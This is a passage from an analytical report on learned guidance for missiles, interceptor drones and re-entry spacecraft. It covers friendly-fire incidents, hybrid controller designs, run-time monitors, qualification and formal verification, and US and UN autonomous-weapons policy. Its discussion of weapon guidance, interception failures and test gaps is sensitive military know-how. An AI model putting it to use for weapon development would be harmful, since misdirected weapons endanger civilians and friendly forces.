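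Refusing to fire in doubtful cases is also dangerous, since the soldiers at Dhahran died after a battery failed to fire. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley notes that the order effectively removed Patriot from the war, because such missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission to fire.

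### Missing a target and striking the wrong one

Patriot separates the choice of a target from the flight towards it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that a radar on the ground detects and identifies the target, and a computer calculates a point of interception. The missile flies towards that point, receives corrections by radio and uses its own radar for the final approach. A learned guidance law would replace part of the system that steers the missile during this flight. If it fails, the missile will usually miss its target rather than switch to a different one, though a miss can be disastrous when the target is a warhead heading for a city.

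A recognition error does, and good guidance makes it worse:

wrong targets struck = wrong targets fired at × hit rate

If a defence mistakenly fires at ten friendly aircraft, it destroys seven on average at a hit rate of 70 per cent, and between nine and ten at 95 per cent. Raising the hit rate without improving recognition therefore makes each mistaken launch more likely to destroy a friendly aircraft.

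In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* reports that the ship's computer had supplied correct altitude data but that the crew misread the situation, which it attributes partly to a poorly designed display. The missiles flew to the target the crew had chosen. In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody was killed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the other jet's crew watched the second missile miss them and fall into the water.

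Most of the faults of 2003 arose before launch, so they would endanger friendly aircraft whatever guidance law the missile used. The Dhahran failure is closer to the problem of learned guidance, because a calculation that worked in expected conditions became steadily worse outside them. But engineers could find the clock error in the code, predict its size for any running time and correct it. GAO could check the correction by repeating the key calculations. A policy's weights contain no single line that an engineer could correct, so the developers would probably have to retrain the network, which could change its behaviour in conditions where it had worked well.

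Recognition and guidance are also harder to separate once a missile relies on its own seeker. In Hawley's account, the interceptor that destroyed the F/A-18 was launched at a missile that didn't exist and then found a real aircraft. If a learned policy steers by whatever its seeker is tracking, as the interceptor drone's policy did when it followed a false target, an error in flight can change the target even when the people who launched the missile identified the original target correctly.

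## Limiting what the learned part can do

Engineers can't correct a policy the way they corrected Patriot's code, but they can limit its influence over the vehicle or add software that takes control away from it when conditions become unfamiliar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) compares designs that give a network different amounts of influence over a simulated spacecraft. It also proposes, but does not test, software that would switch the network off.

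### Three designs for the same spacecraft

The spacecraft is a wingless vehicle whose body generates lift. In the simulation, it descends from 93 kilometres to 10 and slows from about 7.4 kilometres per second to 150 metres per second, at which point a parachute can open. The controller uses two flaps and a set of thrusters to hold three angles close to their commanded values. The researchers give priority to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the vehicle's nose and its direction of flight, because a large error in it can overload or overheat the vehicle.

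The conventional controller responds to the present error in each angle, the error accumulated so far and how fast the angle is changing. It multiplies each of these by a setting called a gain. Engineers chose the gains for 21 points along the expected descent, and the controller interpolates between them. A network can replace or modify this controller.

| Design | Command sent to the vehicle |
|---|---|
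| Direct | The network's output |
| Additive | The conventional command plus a correction from the network |
| Gain-adjusting | The conventional command, with each gain multiplied by a factor of about 0.5 to 2 from the network |

Suppose the angle is off by 3 degrees and the controller has a single gain of 2, so it moves the flap by 6 degrees. A network that can set the gain between 1 and 4 can change this to anything between 3 and 12 degrees, but it can't move the flap the wrong way. A network that adds a correction to the command can, because a correction of −8 degrees turns 6 into −2. The limit is less strict in a real controller, which has several gains, because a network that changes the balance between them can still produce a poor command.

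In the study, the additive network's corrections could be as large as the direct network's commands, so they could outweigh the conventional controller's command even though that controller kept running. Gaudet's hybrid belongs with the gain-adjusting design, as does the Cranfield and Beijing policy that learned only the constant N.

### Results in familiar and new conditions

Fabisch and colleagues trained the networks with a fixed starting attitude, mass and flap speed, varying only the descent path. They then tested the networks with changes absent from training. They compare the designs mostly in graphs, so the table gives rankings instead of success rates.

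| Condition | Direct | Additive | Gain-adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Better than conventional | Better than conventional | Better than conventional, but with a lower best result than the other two designs |
| Starting attitude off by up to 10 degrees | Considerably less stable than conventional | Declined less than direct in most cases | Almost as reliable as conventional |
| Mass distribution rotated by up to 30 degrees | Less robust than conventional | Less robust than conventional | Less robust than conventional |
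| Flaps slower than in training | More robust than conventional | Typically similar to conventional, with more variation | Typically similar to conventional, with more variation |

The tighter limit worked as intended when the starting attitude changed. The gain-adjusting network behaved much like the conventional controller, while the direct network could become unstable even close to the attitude it had trained with. The gain-adjusting design also trained more consistently, which matters if a developer has to retrain the network later.

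The limited network stayed close to the conventional controller, so it also shared that controller's weaknesses. The conventional controller's performance dropped sharply when the flaps responded at less than about half their normal speed, and the direct network coped better. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random actions the direct network tried during training had accidentally prepared it for sluggish flaps. Limiting the network's influence therefore helps when the conventional controller handles the conditions well, but can do harm otherwise.

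### Wider training reversed the ranking

The researchers then used domain randomisation, varying the starting attitude by up to 5 degrees and the mass by up to 20 per cent, along with the mass distribution and the speed of the flaps. They trained three additive and three direct networks and tested each in the same 100 conditions. A descent counted as successful if the vehicle followed the whole path and all three angles stayed within a safe range.

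| Controller | Successful descents out of 100 | Typical error in angle of attack | Error exceeded 2 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 79 | 0.05 degrees | 2.96 degrees |
| Additive, three networks | 93, 93 and 94 | 0.05 to 0.07 degrees | 0.59 to 0.83 degrees |
| Direct, three networks | 100, 99 and 98 | 0.10 to 0.12 degrees | 0.80 to 0.86 degrees |

After this training, the direct networks completed the most descents, although they had been the least reliable with a changed starting attitude. The conventional controller seems to have limited the success rate of the additive networks that were correcting it. The study gives no success rate for the gain-adjusting design after the same training, so it's unknown whether the tighter limit would have lowered the success rate even more.

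These scores mostly describe familiar conditions, because the tests used the range that the randomisation was meant to cover. One possible exception is flap speed. To keep training manageable, the researchers at one stage trained only with flaps close to normal speed, but still tested on much slower ones. It is unclear from the paper whether the networks in the table were trained this way. If they were, the direct networks also handled flaps slower than any they had trained with.

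The conventional controller was at a disadvantage because engineers had chosen its gains for the expected descent, not for the wider range. The learned controllers also moved the flaps more, and their typical thruster command was about 16 to 27 times the conventional controller's.

Fabisch and colleagues call the additive design the most promising, although the direct networks had a higher success rate. They argue that its performance can't fall below the conventional controller's if the vehicle switches the network off in unfamiliar conditions. This is true only if the vehicle switches it off before a bad correction does damage. The guaranteed minimum is also modest, because the conventional controller failed in 21 of the 100 test conditions.

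### A 50 per cent limit on a missile's settings

*Investigating Missile Feedback Control* (Taligatos, Nguyen and Lowenberg, University of Bristol, 2026) similarly limited a learned missile controller. The hybrid could raise or lower a set of tuned gains by at most 50 per cent. The paper compared it with the same kind of controller with fixed gains, and with a network that moved the tail fins directly.

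Compared with the fixed gains, the hybrid improved the rise time to a commanded acceleration by 59 per cent and the settling time by 34 per cent. But it failed to control overshoot, in which the missile briefly accelerates harder than commanded. The direct network had very little overshoot but used its fins excessively. Limiting the gains thus kept fin movements reasonable but didn't ensure a good response, because overshoot depends on how the gains work together.

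Training used commands of up to 5 g, and the tests included one of 10 g. The 59 and 34 per cent are overall figures, so they don't show how well the hybrid did at 10 g, where it had to extrapolate. Taligatos and colleagues also measured responses to single commands, not whole engagements, so the results can't be converted into hit rates. The fixed gains were easier to outperform than an autopilot that varies its gains with altitude and speed.

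### Gaudet's argument about certification

Gaudet's hybrid hit fewer targets than his fully learned controller, but he thinks it would be easier to get approved for flight. Engineers can already check whether an autopilot is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away instead of growing. They approximate the missile's behaviour near one flight condition with linear equations and calculate the margin, or how far the real missile can differ from those equations before it becomes unstable. If the network can only adjust gains, engineers could restrict it to gains that leave an adequate margin. Gaudet suggests this restriction but did not apply it to the hybrid he tested.

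The limit on a network's adjustments must be tight enough to leave a margin for errors in the model of the missile. Suppose an autopilot stays stable as long as its overall response is less than twice as strong as designed. If the real fins are 40 per cent more effective than the model's, the response is 1.4 times as strong and the missile remains stable. If a network has also raised the overall gain by 50 per cent, the response is 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times as strong and the missile is unstable, although either increase alone would have left it stable. To tolerate a 40 per cent error, engineers would have to keep the network's increase below about 43 per cent.

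Gaudet also points out that these methods don't prove even a conventional autopilot stable. The equations aren't linear, particularly at hypersonic speed, and a missile can pass the linear check at a flight condition where it is unstable. The real aerodynamics may also differ greatly from the model. A larger margin helps, but makes the autopilot less responsive. He concludes that engineers need extensive simulation before a flight test in any case, and that they can simulate a fully learned controller just as well.

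Approval of a conventional controller can also depend on the conditions tested. He accepted the settings of his own conventional autopilot as stable if the missile never exceeded its load limit in 5,000 simulated engagements with aerodynamic errors of up to 10 per cent. With errors of up to 40 per cent, both the conventional autopilot and the hybrid exceeded that limit in more than 3 per cent of engagements.

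Still, the argument only narrows the gap between conventional and learned controllers. A linear check covers every small disturbance near a flight condition, as far as the equations hold, whereas simulations cover only the cases someone runs. The check is also weaker for a gain-adjusting network than for fixed gains, because a system that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable if the settings change quickly enough. Engineers would therefore have to limit both how far and how fast the network changes the gains.

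### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether inputs or behaviour have left an approved range. Engineers choose a signal that should change when conditions become unfamiliar, such as one of the policy's inputs, the vehicle's motion or the difference between the policy's command and a conventional controller's. They then set a limit, for example the largest value that occurred in training. In flight, software compares each new value with the limit and, if the value breaches it, hands control to a fallback such as a conventional controller.

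Fabisch and colleagues propose a monitor that would check both the spacecraft's state and the network's output against data stored during training. They describe this comparison as straightforward, and it may be, but stored training data can include flights that went badly, so a familiar reading isn't necessarily one that the network handles well. The network also receives no direct reading of the mass distribution or the speed of the flaps, so a monitor with the same inputs could detect a change in either only after it had affected the vehicle's motion.

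### Which drone failures a monitor might have caught

The policy that van Hamersveld and colleagues flew received the target's estimated distance, the time since the last detection and the filter's uncertainty, so a monitor could have checked all three without another sensor. The flights had no such monitor, but the published details indicate what some simple limits would have done.

| Event | Limit | Likely result |
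|---|---|---|
| Drone turned away from a virtual target in three runs | Largest estimated distance in training | Alarm, if the suspected distance error was the cause |
| Onboard clock ran past its training values | Longest time in training | Alarm |
| Software delivered data too slowly | Longest interval between updates in training | Alarm, possibly before take-off |
| Drone chased a bird or another aircraft | Largest estimated distance in training | Probably no alarm |
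| Estimated distance jumped from 12 to 54 metres in a successful run | A maximum change between readings | False alarm |

The false target is hard to catch because its readings could look normal. The filter calculates distance by assuming a wingspan of about 1.7 metres:

estimated distance = true distance × 1.7 ÷ true wingspan in metres

A bird with a 0.85-metre wingspan at 50 metres therefore looks like a drone 100 metres away, as does a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan at about 590 metres. An independent distance measurement could expose the mismatch, but limiting the estimate would not.

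Limiting the time since the last detection looks more promising. Van Hamersveld and colleagues ended simulated engagements after about four seconds without a detection, so the policy had no training with longer gaps. The gap reached 3.7 seconds during the pursuit of the false target, just short of that cutoff. A limit of 1.5 seconds would have stopped the pursuit, but it would also have interrupted the successful flight in which the software lost the real target for at least 1.7 seconds. A limit of 2.5 seconds might have stopped the pursuit without interrupting the successful flight, but choosing it after seeing the results gives no assurance that it would work on the next flight.

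### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks many times a second has many chances to raise a false alarm. At 50 checks a second, a six-second engagement involves 300 checks. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 per cent. Engineers can require several breaches in a row before the monitor raises an alarm, but this helps less when errors persist. In the drone's simulator, the box drawn around the target could stay wrong for about a second, long enough to fail dozens of consecutive checks.

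Whether false alarms matter depends on the fallback. Let q again be the share of novel engagements, d the share of those that trigger an alarm, and f the share of familiar engagements that trigger a false one. If the handover happens early enough to make no difference by itself, the monitor raises the overall hit rate when

q × d × (fallback's advantage in novel conditions) > (1 − q) × f × (policy's advantage in familiar conditions)

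The hypothetical policy used earlier hits 99 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 27 per cent in novel ones. Suppose the fallback hits 70 and 50 per cent of the time respectively, and the monitor detects 80 per cent of novel engagements.

| False alarms in familiar engagements | Hit rate with 5 per cent novel | Hit rate with 30 per cent novel |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 95.4 per cent | 77.4 per cent |
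| 0 per cent | 96.3 per cent | 82.9 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 95.8 per cent | 82.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 94.9 per cent | 81.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 93.6 per cent | 80.9 per cent |

When 5 per cent of engagements are novel, the monitor does more harm than good once its false-alarm rate exceeds about 3.3 per cent, but when 30 per cent are novel, it's worth having even with far more false alarms. Developers would have to set the limit without knowing what share of engagements will be novel.

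The example assumes that the fallback does better than the policy in unfamiliar conditions, which isn't always true. In Gaudet's simulations, switching from the learned controller to the conventional autopilot would not have raised the hit rate in any tested condition, even with a perfect monitor. The spacecraft's conventional controller would have been a good fallback for the narrowly trained networks after a change in starting attitude, but a bad one for the direct network when the flaps were slow. A useful monitor therefore has to avoid switching in unfamiliar conditions where the fallback is worse.

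### Late alarms

Even a correct alarm is useless if the fallback has no time to act. A missile that accelerates sideways at a constant rate can shift its path by

½ × acceleration × time²

At 100 metres per second squared, a missile can correct its path by 50 metres with one second left, 12.5 metres with half a second left and 50 centimetres with a tenth of a second left. If the monitor takes half a second to confirm a breach when one second remains, three-quarters of the possible correction is lost. The real loss is larger, because the fins and the airframe also take time to respond. Short flights can also rule out other remedies. Gaudet left out an established type of adaptive control partly because earlier work had found the final approach too short for it to be effective.

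The fallback also has to start from whatever position and motion the policy has produced. In Fabisch and colleagues' tests, the conventional controller tolerated altered starting attitudes best, which is encouraging. But those tests began at the top of the descent, in very thin air, and a handover could come when the forces on the vehicle are much greater. In the additive design, the conventional controller is already running, so a handover only requires setting the network's correction to zero. Doing this suddenly could still jolt the vehicle, because the conventional controller's accumulated error built up while the network was also acting.

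### A safe fallback for a missile that can't stop

With no safety pilot to take over, a missile's fallback must be another way of steering or a way of ending the attack.

Conventional guidance may still reach the target if the policy is reacting badly to a sluggish fin or thin air. But if the alarm means that the missile may be following the wrong object, conventional guidance would follow that object too. The missile could instead disarm itself, destroy itself or turn away. Each of these can protect a friendly aircraft, although debris or an unexploded warhead may still fall on people below.

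If an interceptor destroys itself because of a false alarm while approaching a real warhead, the effect is the same as a miss, and there may be no time for another shot. An alarm about control therefore needs a different response from an alarm about the target's identity. A monitor that outputs only "unfamiliar conditions" gives no basis for choosing between the two responses.

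## How a learned system can be qualified, and what US weapons policy requires

Qualifying a learned system means deciding, before anyone uses it, whether the evidence for it is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for qualifying policies trained by reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a drone that navigates by itself. The US Army, which funded the research, wants methods for checking machine learning in weapons.

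The process has seven steps. Developers write the requirements, build the simulator, set the reward and the safety requirements, train the policy, evaluate it, compare it with other trained candidates, and deploy the chosen one. They repeat the middle steps for every candidate algorithm, and add new requirements as they learn from the deployed system. Most of this is ordinary engineering practice, but the way developers choose the evaluation tests is new.

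### From unsafe commands to tests

Choosing the tests starts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established way to find hazards in controlled systems. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists its four steps: analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map which parts of the system control which others, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

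The second step is difficult to apply to a learned policy, because a single network turns readings into commands and has no separate parts to map. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the task into subtasks and analyse each one. For an interceptor, the subtasks might be turning onto a collision course, following the target's manoeuvres and making the last corrections. Analysts have to choose the subtasks by hand, and they could miss a hazard if they divide the task poorly.

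A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The policy may fail to give a needed command, as when an interceptor doesn't turn when its target turns. It may give a command in the wrong context, such as turning because of radome distortion. It may give a command too early or too late, such as turning half a second late. Or it may stop a command too soon, such as straightening out while the line of sight is still rotating. For each case, analysts ask what could cause it and whether it could lead to a loss.

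The developers then test the policy while hiding part of the information from it, adding noise to the sensors or commands, delaying the inputs, or altering the surroundings. In the drone example, a loss meant that the drone came closer to an obstacle than a set minimum distance.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 per cent |
| New type of obstacle | 90 per cent |
| Heavy wind | 55 per cent |
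| Heavy wind, after training with wind | 95 per cent |

Senczyszyn and colleagues don't give the number of flights. All four rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so there may have been as few as 20 flights per condition. With 20 flights each, the fall from 100 to 90 per cent could easily be chance, but the fall to 55 and the recovery to 95 almost certainly could not. Even the baseline's 100 per cent success rate would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

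### A repair for one known weakness

Adding wind to the training raised the drone's score in heavy wind from 55 to 95 per cent. This fixed most of a serious problem that the developers might not have known about without the test. But heavy wind was outside the training distribution in the first test and part of it in the second, so the higher score gives little information about how the drone would cope with other unfamiliar conditions.

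Suppose 10 per cent of flights take place in heavy wind, and another 5 per cent in a condition nobody has thought to test, where the drone succeeds half the time. It always succeeds in the remaining flights.

| Condition | Failures per 1,000 flights before retraining | Failures per 1,000 flights after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy wind | 45 | 5 |
| Untested condition | 25 | 25 |
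| Total | 70 | 30 |

The retraining is well worth doing because it more than halves the failures. However, the untested condition now causes five of every six failures, up from about one in three, and the developers would predict only 5 failures per 1,000 flights from their tests.

This assumes that learning to fly in wind does not worsen performance in other conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report repeating the baseline or obstacle tests after the retraining, so it is unknown whether those scores changed. They could have fallen, since the simulated humanoid runner did worse against normal opponents after training against an adversarial policy.

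Hazard analysis can shorten the list of untested conditions because it prompts engineers to ask about each kind of unsafe command. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation methods fail to identify such hazards systematically. Asking about late commands and then testing with delayed inputs might well have exposed the sensitivity of van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor drone to slow updates. The drone also chased a bird or aircraft, a failure that is harder to anticipate because an analyst would have to think of adding a false target.

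If retraining isn't enough, developers can restrict use, for example by forbidding flights in heavy wind. Thomas (2024) describes a flight-test programme for simulation-trained drone agents in which the aircraft clipped commands that were too large and disabled the agent if it exceeded speed or altitude limits. The agent had its own copy of those limits, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. Weather restrictions also work for a missile, because a crew can check the weather before launch, but restrictions based on the target's behaviour don't, because the target can start weaving after launch.

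### What a proof can cover

Senczyszyn and colleagues plan to combine their process with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of sampled tests. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers computed a very large table of the best advice for each situation, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce a version of it in far less memory. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

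In 2017, researchers at Stanford University published a verification method called Reluplex and applied it to these networks. One property they checked was, roughly, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, close and approaching. They gave exact ranges for "straight ahead", "close" and "approaching", so a proof covers every combination of inputs within those ranges, including any that a million random tests would miss.

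Such a proof is possible because each artificial neuron in these networks simply outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any given set of neurons that output zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, too many to try one by one, but the solver can rule out huge groups of them at once. It searches for an input that violates the property. If none exists, the property is proved, and if the solver finds one, engineers can study the failure. Reluplex proved many of the properties, found violations of others and ran out of time on some.

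A guidance law with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let r be the rotation rate of the line of sight in radians per second, and let

command = 3,000 × max(0, r) − 5,000 × max(0, r − 0.1)

in metres per second squared. The property is that the missile never turns the wrong way, meaning that the command is never negative, for any r from 0 to 0.2. Up to 0.1, the second neuron gives zero and the command is 3,000r, which can't be negative. From 0.1 to 0.2, the command is 500 − 2,000r, which falls from 300 to 100 but stays positive. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs, and the property holds.

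At r = 0.3, the command is −100, and the missile turns away from its target. The proof is still correct, because it applied only up to r = 0.2. Like a test score, a proof holds only over a limited range of conditions, but the proof's range is written down. This is an advantage because a run-time monitor can check whether r has passed 0.2, whereas nobody can list every condition that a set of training flights covered.

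Proving that a missile will hit its target is harder than proving a rule about one output, such as "never turn the wrong way at this instant." A hit depends on hundreds of commands and on how the missile, the air and the target respond to them. Engineers would need equations for all of these, and the proof would hold only for those equations. The real missile may still miss if its fins are slower than the modelled ones or its radome bends the signal more. For a policy with memory, the proof would also have to cover whole sequences of readings.

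A proof about the policy also doesn't show that the sensor readings are correct. If the seeker is tracking a bird, the policy can satisfy every proven property while steering the missile towards the bird. A proof that treats numbers as exact may not cover rounding in the onboard computer, and a tiny rounding error in Patriot's clock was enough to leave a barracks undefended.

Formal verification is still the strongest tool for checking simple rules that must never be broken, such as a limit on the commanded load. It also covers weaknesses an opponent might search for, as long as they occur within the specified range of inputs and break the specified rule. It can't replace flight tests as evidence of a hit rate.

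### The status of Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on testing such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which may be out of date. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In the week of the 3 September deadline, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, still described the update as a future task.

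It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans for autonomous weapons as of 2 December but does not mention the directive, which is weak evidence either way. The requirements described here come from the January 2023 text.

The order worried some members of Congress. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions instead of rewriting the whole policy.

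### Realistic tests and adaptive adversaries

The 2023 directive requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. The requirement applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". An example would be the interceptor drone's aggressive turn back towards a target it had already flown through.

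Training an opponent against the finished guidance policy would meet the directive's requirement on adversaries better than a fixed list of target manoeuvres. The directive doesn't prescribe this or any other method, and it sets no minimum hit rate or number of tests. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It requires rigorous tests of AI in weapons but leaves the details to others, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes somewhat too far in stating that the policy doesn't cover testing protocols for AI.

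The directive's main concern is unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 raise this concern. A missile that misses has also failed under the directive, whose definition of failure includes an inability to perform as intended. But the directive's call to minimise failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it states that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. A guidance policy whose hit rate drops sharply in new conditions could therefore satisfy the rule on unintended engagements and still be ineffective as a weapon.

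A weapon must also end an engagement or request operator input if it can't stay within the intended time, area and other limits. An interceptor in its last second of flight has no time to request input, so it would have to end the engagement by itself.

### When a weapon needs senior review

US policy requires three senior officials to approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

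| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile that locks on after launch, with procedures to keep other objects out of its seeker's view | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised system defending a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other equipment | Autonomous | No |
| Missile that searches an area and chooses its own target to destroy | Autonomous | Yes, outside the exempt defensive uses |
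| Approved autonomous weapon with substantially different algorithms, outside the scope of its approval | Autonomous | Yes, again |

Replacing proportional navigation with a learned policy changes how a missile reaches its target, but the operator still chooses the target. Learned guidance alone would therefore not trigger senior review of an ordinary homing missile. Many interceptors would be exempt anyway because they belong to supervised defensive systems. Officials still have to document why a weapon is exempt, and the testing requirements still apply.

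The distinction makes sense for questions of human judgement but is a poor guide to technical risk. A missile with a thoroughly tested conventional guidance law needs review if it selects its own targets, while a missile with a new kind of controller doesn't need review if a person selects the targets. The class also depends on what the designers intend. Lock-on-after-launch missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view. If such a missile follows an unexpected aircraft, the engagement is unintended, but the missile still counts as semi-autonomous.

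The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive a required review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on these waivers, in a provision that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as "Notification of waivers". Outsiders know little about how often reviews take place. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unproductive questions to the Pentagon about this.

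### Testing again after a change

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested appropriately to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. New operating states need their own tests. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require more testing. This monitoring amounts to watching for distribution shift, and it is required for homing missiles as well as for weapons that need senior review.

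The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new data. Rapid reprogramming is useful when an enemy finds a weakness, but the old version's test results do not strictly bound the retrained policy's miss rate. A check limited to critical safety features might also not detect a drop in the hit rate. Developers could rerun the old simulated tests overnight, but flight tests take much longer.

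A separate policy may reduce repeat reviews of weapons used against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises an order of 28 September 2026 that bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The order also requires officials to use other agencies' test results to speed up approval, and to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November.

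The order has a sound motive, since a base without a working defence is also at risk. Its effect on learned interceptors would depend on what counts as a material change. An official may see a new site as the same use, but different birds and air traffic there could change how often the detection software picks out a false target. A slower onboard computer might also seem unimportant, but slow updates were among the suspected causes of the interceptor drone's early failures.

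### Fewer people to check the tests

Much of the directive relies on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational tests, meaning tests of weapons under realistic conditions. The office also oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides which changes require new operational tests.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the smaller office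 might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

The cut reduced the number of people outside the services who can question a test plan or its results. It didn't end operational testing, because the services run most of the tests themselves. The reduction matters more for learned systems than for familiar ones, because a good score can reflect a narrow choice of test conditions, and someone with the time and expertise has to ask which conditions the testers left out.

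The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make testing less independent of the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Testers there might understand drones better than those in a general office. But Vincent reports that the planned command's approved mission includes building uncrewed weapons rapidly. That mission would give the command a reason to accept weak evidence.

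Monitoring for changed conditions doesn't yet seem to be routine in Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were tools for tasks such as processing surveillance, so these answers don't prove that anyone breached the directive.

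### The UN talks

International agreements are even less specific about reliability. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2019, they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one on risk assessment and mitigation throughout design, testing and deployment, but the principles set no standard for predictability or reliability.

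In a report adopted in 2023, the treaty's expert group also said that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits could help with a learned system by keeping it closer to the conditions its developers tested.

Predictability and reliability have come up repeatedly in the talks, but by the end of 2025 the group had not agreed on a measurable standard for either. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Its mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A general duty to make weapons reliable would still let each country choose its own test conditions.
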